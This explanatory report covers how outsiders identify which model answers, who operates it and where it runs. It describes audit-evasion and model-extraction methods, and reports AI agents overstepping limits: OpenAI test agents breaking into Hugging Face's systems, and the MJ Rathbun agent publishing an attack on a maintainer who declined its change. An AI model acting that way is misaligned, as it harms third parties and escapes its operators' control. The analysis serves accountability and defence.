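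Zhang and colleagues chose three of the 17 services for their popularity and range of models, labelled them A, E and H, and tested eight models on each between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, which represents a service's replies as a point and reports the nearest known model and the distance to it. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83 per cent) were nearest to a model other than the one advertised. Another three (12.50 per cent) matched the advertised model, but their distance from it was more than 25 per cent greater than the official service's.

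| Model on sale | Service | Nearest known model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A and E | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A and H | DeepSeek-Chat |

Some of these 11 results are much better evidence of cheating than others. Service A's DeepSeek-Reasoner is one of the stronger cases because it resembled the cheaper model that answers without reasoning first and also scored 39 percentage points below the official service on a mathematics competition. But in four of the 11 cases, the nearest match was a larger or newer model related to the one being sold. A reseller has little reason to supply GPT-5 to customers who paid for GPT-5-mini, so the test may have confused closely related models.

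The finding that two services had replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, is also doubtful. On the same mathematics competition, they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues ran another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on those problems and it solved about 3 per cent of them, so a 9-billion-weight model is unlikely to have come so close to GPT-5. By LLMmap's measure, both services were also further from GLM-4-9B than any of the eight official services was from its own reference. They did differ from the official GPT-5 in some way, but GLM-4-9B may only have been the closest match on LLMmap's list.

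To see how often the method errs, the researchers built six endpoints, three honest and three with a swapped model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint 3 per cent of the time and missed a swap 5 per cent of the time. A second test, which compares samples of whole replies, missed about 19 per cent of swaps. If the 3 per cent rate held for the commercial services, honest resellers would have produced about one failure in 24, rather than the 11 observed. But that rate comes from only three honest endpoints, which did not reproduce everything a real reseller might add to a request.

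Passing the identity check did not guarantee good service either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on a medical exam was about 37 per cent, against 84 per cent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, an identity test alone would not detect this because the weights are the same.

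The study tested three of 17 services and did not choose them at random, so it does not show how common substitution is among resellers in general. Its findings still undermine research that relied on these services, because a paper that reports how safely "GPT-5" behaves may describe some other model without its authors or readers being able to tell.

### What outputs reveal about a model's design

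Developers often keep a model's dimensions secret even when its name is public. One such dimension is the hidden width, the length of the list of numbers that the model uses internally to represent a text at each step. The scores the model assigns to possible next tokens can reveal it.

In its last step, a model multiplies this list, h, by a fixed table of weights, W, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary: z = Wh. For example, a toy model might have a hidden width of 2 and a vocabulary of four words. Its W could make the score for "red" the first number in h, the score for "blue" the second, the score for "green" the sum of the two, and the score for "black" twice the first minus the second.

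| Prompt | Hidden numbers | red | blue | green | black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider sees only the four columns of scores. Each score for prompt C is twice the corresponding score for B minus the one for A, so C adds no new information. The same is true of any further prompt. Although each row has four scores, all the rows lie in a two-dimensional space because the model computes each row from two hidden numbers. In mathematical terms, the table has rank 2.

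A real model might have a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. After 4,096 sufficiently varied prompts, every further row of scores is a combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors make this only approximately true, so researchers use singular value decomposition to measure how much each independent direction contributes to the scores. The contributions drop sharply after the 4,096th direction, matching the hidden width.

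Two teams, Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues, published this attack independently in 2024. At the time, APIs did not return every score, but they let customers raise or lower a chosen token's score, a feature called logit bias. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 50 per cent, and it rises to 53.4 per cent when the customer lowers another token's score by one. The other token must then have had a probability of 10 per cent. By repeating this for every token, an attacker could rebuild the whole row. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the table W itself, apart from a rotation that outputs alone cannot determine.

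Most large providers have since removed or restricted logit bias, perhaps because of these results. Where it remains, it may leak more than anyone knew in 2024. The earlier attacks recovered the differences between scores but not their absolute level, since adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that rounding exposes the level. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.01 to 9.98 gives 9.99, but adding 0.01 to 10.0 changes nothing. Computers round in a similar way, so whether a tiny bias changes the model's choice of token depends on how large the scores are. In theory, under stated assumptions about the arithmetic, an attacker can recover two scores exactly with at most 52 queries. Chen and Gong extracted a small model's output table, up to a change of coordinates,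 from its token choices alone. They also describe a simple defence, which is to subtract the largest score from all the others before adding the bias.

Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how much information an API without logit bias still leaks in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. They assumed the customer sees only the chosen token, its probability, and how long the reply took. They sent strings of mixed scripts and symbols that left the model very unsure what comes next, and sampled each one up to a million times. The model then produced many different tokens, and those that appeared under nearly all the prompts formed a table like the one above.

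In a test on 32 open models whose true dimensions could be checked, the method's estimates of hidden width were off by 23 per cent on average. The estimates were exact for four models and within 10 per cent for 12, but off by 49 to 64 per cent for the hardest ones. Small models are easier, so the average makes the method look somewhat better than it is on larger ones. For models of 4 to 30 billion weights, the error in width averaged about 40 per cent.

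An attacker can use timing to roughly estimate a model's depth, the number of layers it passes a text through. With very long prompts, the time before the first token appears grows roughly in proportion to depth × width × the square of the prompt's length. An attacker who has measured known models on similar machines and estimated the width can therefore estimate the depth, then use both to calculate an approximate number of weights. For models of more than 3 billion weights, estimates of depth and total size were wrong by about 50 per cent on average, even when Ellis and colleagues supplied the correct width.

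The cost would deter most people. A typical estimate of width took about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 attack. At the $2 per million input tokens that Miao and colleagues recorded for GPT-6 Sol, it would cost more than $800,000. The customer would also have to send each string of gibberish hundreds of thousands of times, which a provider could easily notice. The largest model tested had 30 billion weights, far fewer than GLM-5.3-Flash's 320 billion, so nobody has shown that the method works on a leading commercial model.

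With the 2024 attacks, an outsider could measure a hidden width exactly, but the tighter rules allow only an expensive estimate that may be badly wrong. An estimate with a 40 per cent error hardly narrows the candidates for an unnamed model. Testing what a model knows may be a cheaper way to estimate its size. Ellis and colleagues describe a method by Li, also from 2026, that uses obscure factual questions. Storing more facts takes more weights, so the share of right answers roughly indicates the model's size.

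### How honest hosts fail the tests

An audit of outputs compares the behaviour of two services, so a genuine model can fail if its host has changed its behaviour without changing its weights. Miao and colleagues measured this by altering the settings of four genuine models and then auditing them. When they only added a neutral system prompt or made small changes to the settings, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of audits, but some of these changes made the other three models fail often. Instructions such as answering in lower case or in a particular data format made the DeepSeek model fail at least 99 per cent of audits.

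When an audit compares the outputs of two services, a p-value below 0.05 is evidence that they behave differently. The cause might be a swapped model, a hidden prompt, a search tool or a changed setting, and the test alone cannot distinguish between these. A relay that adds a harmless instruction to every request could therefore look fraudulent.

A model's outputs can also reveal the hardware and software running it. Different chips and programs add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and therefore the rest of the reply. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that recognise the software running a model and the type of chip it runs on. They were right about 99.7 per cent of the time for chatbots with their own system prompts,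 provided the attacker had first extracted the prompt. This could help someone work out who hosts a model. The rounding differences also mean that two honest hosts with the same weights can produce measurably different text.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tried to find questions whose answers don't depend on details such as the system prompt. They use facts that are neither well known nor very obscure, such as the length of a minor railway tunnel. A model may repeatedly give the same wrong length, while other models give different lengths. Well-known facts don't work because most models answer them alike, and very obscure ones don't work because a model's answer changes each time. On the facts in between, the models studied repeated their own earlier answers 84 to 93 per cent of the time, while other models gave those answers 44 to 79 per cent of the time.

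Their audit first measures how often the genuine model gives different answers to the same prompt. It flags a service only if its answers differ from the stored ones more often than this normal variation can explain. Across 16 commercial models, it caught all 155 swaps for a model in the same price class or a cheaper one, with no false alarms in 16 trials without a swap. When the researchers varied the deployment settings on five models, it caught 60 out of 60 swaps, with no false alarms in 30 trials. None of the four rival methods they ran under the same settings caught every swap without a false alarm.

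Sixteen trials without a false alarm do not rule out a high false-alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged 17 per cent of honest services would still make no errors in 16 trials about one time in 20. The 30 further trials make so high a rate unlikely, but they covered only five models and six configurations, and real hosts may run models in ways that the trials did not cover.

Fang and colleagues also audited 28 endpoints on six relay platforms and flagged seven, mostly ones claiming to offer expensive proprietary models. At a 5 per cent error rate, one or two would have been flagged even if all 28 had run the models as advertised, so some of the seven probably ran a different model or an altered version of the advertised one. Fang and colleagues call the seven inconsistent with their references and recommend further investigation, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

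False accusations are a greater danger when auditors test many services and few of them cheat. If 50 of 1,000 relays swap models, a test that catches all 50 but wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest relays would also flag about 48 honest ones, so almost half of the accusations would be wrong. An auditor can reduce these errors by repeating the audit with new questions and by asking the relay's operator about its system prompt and settings before publishing a name. Repetition alone won't clear a relay if a harmless instruction causes the mismatch, because the relay will fail every time.

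### Mixing and disguise

Hosts that cheat can make detection harder by serving the genuine model most of the time. As the example with the sevens showed, detection then takes more queries but is still possible. In simulations where 15 per cent of requests went to a different model, Fang and colleagues' method detected the swap 95 per cent of the time. Miao and colleagues also estimated the share of requests that were swapped. When the true share was half, their estimates were typically off by 6 percentage points after 250 requests, and by less than 2 after 2,500.

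Both teams simulated a host that randomly chooses which requests to swap. A host that reads the requests can avoid detection more effectively by sending anything that looks like a test to the genuine model. A question that asks for a random letter is easy to recognise when it is repeated 50 times. If the host recognises all of the auditor's questions, the auditor tests only the genuine model, however many queries it sends. The best defence is to use questions that resemble ordinary traffic and to replace them often. Fang and colleagues generate new questions for each model for this reason, and White and colleagues' ordinary conversations would be hard to filter out. Neither team claims that its questions would work against a host that could recognise them perfectly.

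An operator who only wants to hide which model it runs can have a second model rewrite every reply, which is simpler than imitating a particular model. White and colleagues tried this against their program for matching conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter. Rewriting lowered the AUC by 0.10, but with ten conversations per agent it was back at 0.94, which suggests that the program relies on what an agent says as well as how it says it.

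That result concerns linking two conversations, not identifying the model behind them. White and colleagues note that an earlier method from He and colleagues for identifying models from their text failed when the text was paraphrased. A classifier that relies on word choice and punctuation might well identify the rewriting model instead of the original. Rewriting therefore probably hides a model's identity better than it hides the link between a scammer's two accounts. It also makes every reply slower and more expensive, and may introduce mistakes.

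The most thorough way to disguise a swap is to train a cheap model to copy an expensive one's replies. Zhang and colleagues point out that a good enough copy could pass both tests they used, so a pass means only that the auditor found no sign of a swap. No test of text can rule out a perfect imitation, though a copy that good would also give customers most of what they paid for. Remote attestation, a chip's signed statement about the software it is running, avoids this problem by checking the machine instead of the text, but the host must agree to provide it.

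## Who operates a model

Identifying a chatbot's model from its replies doesn't reveal who runs the chatbot, because thousands of customers may use the same model. Finding the operator requires other evidence, such as payment records, server logs and account details, most of it held by private companies.

### Deciding, stopping and being found

The travel agency is clearly the operator of its chat assistant, because it decides what the assistant is for and can stop it. The definition is harder to apply when several parties share these powers, or when nobody is watching the model.

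Suppose a hobbyist rents a server, installs an agent (a program that lets a model take a series of actions without asking before each one), tells it to contribute to software projects, and goes on holiday. The company that owns the server could stop the agent by shutting the machine down. The company that provides the model could stop it by cancelling the hobbyist's API key, the code that identifies a paying customer. But neither company chose the agent's task or is likely to know that the agent exists, so the hobbyist is the operator, even while away. Both companies have billing records that could lead to the hobbyist, but a stranger who receives a message from the agent sees only a screen name.

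A scam chatbot sold as a service has two kinds of operator. The seller writes the system prompt, runs the software and can shut it down for everyone. Each buyer pays a monthly fee, picks the victims and can end only their own campaign. If police arrest one buyer, the seller and the other buyers can carry on. Under White and colleagues' method of matching conversations, two unrelated gangs that rent the same chatbot could look like one. Tracing the bot's base model would lead only to its developer, who may have no connection with the seller or the buyers.

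An agent can also do things that nobody asked for. It seems most sensible to say that the operator is still whoever set the task and could have stopped the agent, and to treat blame as a separate question. Otherwise an operator could disown an agent by giving it vague instructions. An agent that breaks into a company's computers without being told to still has an operator, even if the operator didn't expect the break-in.

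### The Hugging Face intrusion

For about a day in July 2026, two companies investigated parts of the same incident without realising it. Hugging Face, the site where developers publish weights, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had entered part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported more than 17,000 recorded events and said the company had informed law enforcement, but didn't name an operator. The company also didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested that it could have been a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

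Neither suggestion was right. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models were its own and that it had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue said his company had suspected a leading AI laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. He said this after OpenAI's announcement, so it is hard to know how firm the suspicion had been. In any case, an agent that sophisticated could have come from several laboratories or from any government with similar tools.

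Hugging Face had an unusually good record of what the intruding agents did. According to its timeline of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the agents worked from an outside party's code sandbox, an environment for running programs. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while stopping the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes passages stating that the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions and matched them with its own platform logs. It could also match some of the actions with answers that the agents had submitted to a test.

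The intruder's choice of files was another clue to its operator. The only customer content it opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of hacking ability. Most thieves would have little use for the answers to such a test, so the operator was probably someone running one, which could be any laboratory, university or security company that used the tests. Hugging Face published this analysis six days after OpenAI's announcement and with OpenAI's help, so it doesn't show how much Hugging Face had worked out on its own by 16 July.

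The attack's network address was misleading because the outside sandbox belonged to a customer of Modal, a company that runs other people's code on its machines. An investigator who stopped at that address would have accused Modal or its customer. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) notes that even after OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face had to revise its timeline to make clear that nobody had compromised Modal's own infrastructure. The agents had used an unsecured endpoint that the customer had set up.

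OpenAI, the operator, had the other half of the evidence but did not at first connect it with the break-in at Hugging Face. According to its later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates this contact to 16 July.

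On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff linked the activity to an ExploitGym test but had no sign yet that it involved Hugging Face. The next day they searched files that the agents had left in an account at an outside storage service and found Hugging Face credentials, the secret codes that give access to accounts and machines. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.

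The two companies then compared what they had found:

| Evidence | OpenAI's investigation | Hugging Face's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | In files the agents had stored | Two already replaced after the break-in |
| Account at the outside storage service | Used by the agents to store files | Present in the evidence |
| Name of an internal OpenAI server | Known to be OpenAI's own | Present in the evidence |

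The matching credentials alone would not have proved that the intruder was OpenAI's agents, because the agents had collected some Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed on the internet, where another intruder could have found them. OpenAI's report says only that the match meant both companies might have been investigating the same incident. The shared storage account made coincidence much less likely, and the server's name connected the intruder to OpenAI's network. OpenAI also had records of its agents' actions, which no outsider could have seen.

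Of all outsiders, Hugging Face had the best chance of identifying OpenAI without OpenAI's help, because its evidence included the server's name. How useful the name was before 20 July depends on when Hugging Face found it and whether it was recognisably OpenAI's. A careful investigator would also have considered that an intruder might plant a rival's server name to mislead people. Hugging Face could perhaps have strongly suspected OpenAI, but it needed OpenAI's records to be sure.

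People with less access had less evidence of who operated the agents. SC World's *Dead drops in public* describes how a threat-monitoring service automatically catalogued two public repositories where the agents stored files. The service listed 544 objects and retrieved 510, including the agents' tools and the output of their commands. The uploads covered about eight and a half hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The service could see in detail what the agents were doing during that time, but its report relies on statements from OpenAI and Hugging Face for the operator's name. The report is therefore good evidence that outsiders could observe the attack, but it provides none that they could attribute it.

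Identifying the model would not have revealed its operator either. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone on sale that month, so even after a perfect match, every OpenAI customer would have been a candidate. The unreleased model, which did most of the work, had no public reference to match against. The developer, the operator and the owner of the test environment were one company in this case, but an investigator couldn't have assumed that in advance.

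Some commentators disagreed over whether to say that OpenAI carried out the Hugging Face hack. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said that, as far as anyone could tell, the agent had carried out the hack "all by itself". Hannes Cools of the University of Amsterdam objected that people had decided to switch off the safeguards and had written instructions calling for complex attacks. Both can be right, because the agents chose Hugging Face as a target, while OpenAI chose the task, supplied the machines and could end the test.

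OpenAI's power to stop the agents was of little use until its staff understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI's report says that an alert on 27 June, before the break-in, led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were exploring the internal network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. An operator's role can thus be hidden from its own staff, when the people able to stop a model don't know that its actions are theirs to stop.

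Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under American computer-crime law, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. During the five days between the two announcements, no outsider could have ruled out that a Chinese company's model was responsible. A government that felt it had to respond immediately might have blamed the wrong country.

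### Operators who came forward

The public learned who was behind the Hugging Face intrusion because the operator disclosed it. In two earlier cases, concealed operators also came forward, though only one gave a name.

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, declined the change under the project's policy on AI contributions. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh knew from its account that it was an agent, but he could not tell who had set it up or whether a person had told it to attack him.

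Shambaugh wrote about the episode on his blog, and within about ten days someone claiming to be the operator came forward anonymously. This person described the agent as an experiment in contributing to scientific software and denied ordering or reviewing the attack. The agent had used models from several providers, so no single provider would have seen everything it did.

The operator's statement appeared on the agent's own website, which is reasonable evidence that whoever wrote it controlled the agent. But the agent could also publish there, so the post's location couldn't prove that a person had written it. The denial was even harder to check, because Shambaugh could read the agent's posts and the instructions the operator chose to release, but not the private messages between the operator and the agent. He learned something about why the agent existed, but not whom to hold responsible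 for it.

The other case began in November 2024, when researchers at the University of Zurich started posting AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to know whether a model could persuade real people. Their accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months, and some claimed personal histories, such as being a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, but the researchers did not disclose theirs.

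The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators complained to the university and told their users in late April, naming the university but not the individual researchers. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company had detected many of the fake accounts, but this evidently did not lead the moderators to the university. A platform can recognise from an account's behaviour that it is automated or false, and suspend it, without knowing who runs it.

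The operator in the Zurich case was an institution with an ethics committee, a public address and a reputation to protect, so moderators could complain to it once they knew its name. Shambaugh had only an anonymous statement. Neither case is typical of concealed operators, because the public rarely hears about those who keep quiet.

### Many accounts, one customer

An operator can also hide from the company that provides the model by using an unofficial relay, because the provider sees the relay's accounts and not the customers behind them. Zhang and colleagues found that customers who use these relays often can't tell which model answers them.

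Companies have a reason to hide in this way when they want to train a model on another model's outputs, a practice called distillation. The customer sends many questions to a strong model, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Small businesses and researchers often do this with models whose terms allow it. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. A Chinese rival that wanted Claude's answers would therefore need accounts that appeared to belong to someone else.

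In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American civilian cyber-defence agency, accused six companies based in China of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Government agencies may have intelligence that developers lack, but they also have reasons to keep it secret, which makes their conclusions difficult for outsiders to check.

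Anthropic had published figures of its own in February. It said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude:

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |

That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. A provider that looks at one account at a time may see nothing unusual. According to Anthropic, one relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, replaced those that Anthropic closed, and mixed the distillation requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

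Providers find such networks by looking for things accounts share. Anthropic said it used network addresses, details attached to requests, shared payment methods, the timing of traffic and, in some cases, information from other companies. Any one of these clues can be misleading on its own. Thousands of people at a university may share a network address, and a popular coding tool may send similar requests for all its users.

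A second clue can make flagging much more accurate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to a distillation campaign. A suspicious pattern of questions appears in 90 per cent of the campaign's accounts and 1 per cent of the others. The provider flags 900 campaign accounts but also 9,990 innocent ones, so only about 8 per cent of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign. It then keeps only those that share a payment card with another flagged account. If half of the flagged campaign accounts do, but only one in 1,000 of the flagged innocent ones, the provider is left with 450 campaign accounts and about 10 innocent ones, so nearly 98 per cent of the remaining accounts belong to the campaign.

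The calculation assumes the two clues are independent for innocent accounts. A relay can break that assumption because it may pay for all its accounts with a few cards and send every customer's requests through the same software. Innocent people who use the relay would then share both clues with the campaign. The provider could be almost certain that one business controls the accounts and still not know which of its customers wanted the answers.

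Naming the laboratory requires evidence that links it to the requests sent through the relay. Anthropic said that details attached to requests led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Such a match is much stronger evidence than a shared address, unless someone planted the details. For MiniMax, Anthropic said the timing also fitted the company's public product plans. That is weaker evidence, since other companies may want the same abilities at about the same time.

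Anthropic expressed high confidence in its attributions, but it did not publish the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. Releasing the records would expose customers' data and show the relays which mistakes to avoid. The later government advisory makes the general accusation more credible, but to judge a claim about any one account or laboratory, outsiders still have to trust the provider's reading of evidence that only it can see.

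### Identifiers for agents

Agents now visit websites, write to strangers and buy things, so people who have no dealings with the model's provider have reason to ask who operates them. Most agent products do little to help them find out. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and several other universities, examined 30 agent products. For 21, it found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Seven published stable details that a website could use to recognise the agent's traffic. About as many made their traffic look like it came from an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection.

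These counts describe what companies documented, so an agent may behave better or worse than its entry suggests. They also cover well-known products from identifiable companies, and would leave out a hobbyist's agent or a scam service.

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier, similar to a car's number plate. The identifier would be linked to information about the system, such as its developer, any certificates it holds and any past incidents. A shop could refuse to deal with AI agents without an identifier, and a person harmed by an agent could report its identifier to whoever issued it.

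Part of this already works on the web through digital signatures. The company that runs an agent creates two matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website uses the published key to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. If the signature is valid, the website knows that the request came from OpenAI's service, but it can't identify the operator, the customer who gave the agent its task.

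To make the operator findable as well, the issuer of the identifier would need to know who the operator is, which raises serious privacy objections. If an agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a newspaper and a political forum, the three can combine their records and learn a great deal about one person. Each visit also narrows the group of people the operator could be. Using a different identifier for each site would prevent the sites from matching records this way, but the issuer could still link them all. Its list of people and their agents would attract thieves, and a government could demand it to find a dissident or a newspaper's source.

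Anonymous credentials can make the list unnecessary. They let an agent prove that some registered person stands behind it without revealing which one, even to the issuer. The pharmacy, the newspaper and the forum then learn nothing they could combine. But if the agent publishes false accusations about someone, the victim can't find the operator either. Any scheme that lets a court find the operator requires one party, or several acting together, to hold the means of identifying operators, and everyone else's privacy depends on how well those means are guarded.

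The most reasonable compromise may be a separate identifier for each site, with the operator's name held by an issuer that releases it only under a court order. Splitting the record between two issuers would make abuse harder, because neither could identify an operator alone. This would do little to protect people in countries where courts do what the government wants. If they went without identifiers to stay safe, they would lose access to any site that required them, so a rule meant to catch scammers could most harm people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

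Identifiers also work only if software presents the correct ones. A scam service can leave them out or register under a stolen name. The agents that entered Hugging Face used other people's credentials and worked from a machine belonging to another company's customer, so a website that checked identifiers might have found none, or found someone else's.

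## Where a model can be reached on the network

Someone may know where to send a model requests without being able to find out who operates it. A model's network location is its endpoint, which may be an IP address or a web domain followed by a path that selects one service. In many APIs, all of a company's models share one address, and the sender picks a model by naming it in the request. To reach an unlisted model this way, the sender needs its name as well as the address.

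The endpoint can be far from the accelerators, because large services keep front-end servers in many cities to accept customers' connections and forward the requests to a data centre. With anycast, front ends in London and Tokyo can share one IP address, and the network carries each request to a nearby one. A relay hides the machine more thoroughly, because the customer sees only the relay's address. Conversely, a satellite picture can show a data centre without revealing any address at which its computers accept requests.

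### The Mythos access case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access to named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

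The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model made an educated guess about its online location, according to Bloomberg passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. A data breach at Mercor, a training startup that works with several AI developers, had revealed the format Anthropic used for other models' locations. Bloomberg's source also had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for another company. The group met in a Discord channel devoted to unreleased models and ran bots that searched GitHub and other sites for details developers had left exposed.

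Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. The guess, the help from the Mercor breach and the group's claim to have reached other unreleased Anthropic models all come from Bloomberg's unnamed source. The source also said that the group had avoided cybersecurity prompts and built simple websites instead, partly to escape detection. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported the report, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). They are good evidence that the group could use the model, but weaker evidence of how it got in or what it did there.

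Many outlets repeated the story, but they mostly drew on Bloomberg, so they add little confirmation. They also differ on how the users got in. The Next Web describes a guessed web address, whereas a commentator quoted by Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, said the users had reportedly only changed a model name. Both could be loose descriptions of the same act. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* adds that the users exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to security-testing vendors. Kyars (2026), a blogger who compared the reports, found no credible public source for the exact endpoint or model name and warned against any version of the story that claimed to know it.

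If the report is right, the group needed both the address and the contractor's access. They needed the address to use the contractor's login for Mythos, and a correct guess at the address should have been refused without that login. Checking permissions mattered more than keeping the address secret. If the server had checked whether the account was entitled to use Mythos, the group would have failed even with the exact address. A less predictable address would have kept them out only until somebody disclosed it. Kyars also argues that many internal addresses are guessable and that the failure lay in permissions tied too loosely to the vendor's environment. The Next Web treats the case as a failure of vendor security as much as a failure to govern the model.

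An address built from a fixed pattern can be easy to guess. Suppose the pattern has two unknown parts, and an outsider can think of 20 possibilities for one and 30 for the other. That leaves 600 candidates, or about 9.2 bits of uncertainty, and a program that tried one per second would finish in ten minutes. In the Mythos case, the hardest part to guess, the model's name, was already public. A random 128-bit string would make guessing impractical, but every legitimate user's software would have to contain it, and an address known to thousands of people won't stay secret for long. David Lindner of the security company Contrast Security estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*).

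Lindner said that if a Discord group had got in, China already had too. He offered no evidence that a state had succeeded, though he may be right that one would try. The group relied on a contractor's permission, which a state would have had to obtain some other way.

Amazon also hosts Mythos but doesn't rely on this kind of secret. AWS's public page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives the model's launch date, describes it as a restricted preview and lists limits such as a context window of one million tokens. Only approved customers can use the model.

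An unlisted address can still help detect intruders, since a request from an account whose holder was never told the address is suspicious. That evidently didn't happen here, because a reporter uncovered the access before Anthropic did, according to Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. According to the April accounts, Anthropic had announced an investigation but no findings, and outsiders couldn't tell when the group's access ended or whether it really extended to other models.

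### Servers that anyone can find

Anthropic meant to keep strangers out of Mythos, but many people who run models on their own machines have put them on the open internet with no login. Most of the evidence concerns Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them on a home computer or a rented server. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. The owner can expose it to the internet by changing one setting, as Briefly's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* explains.

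A scanner can find model servers that are directly reachable on the internet by trying every address. IPv4 addresses, the older and still common kind, have 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion of them. A scanner that sends a million short requests a second can try them all in about 72 minutes. An Ollama server that receives a request returns a description of itself, including the functions its models support. This kind of scan is less effective against an endpoint that shares a front end with thousands of other services, because the scanner must also know the right domain and path.

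Researchers from the security company SentinelOne and from Censys, which maps the internet by scanning it, looked for reachable Ollama servers over 293 days for SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*. They recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 separate hosts in 130 countries, according to the text reprinted in Red Sky Alliance's *Silent Brothers*. The hosts belonged to 4,032 networks, each run by one organisation such as an internet provider or a university. A little over 30 per cent of the hosts were in China, and the United States and Germany had some of the next largest shares, according to The Hacker News (2026). Some hosts were on home connections and others were cloud machines.

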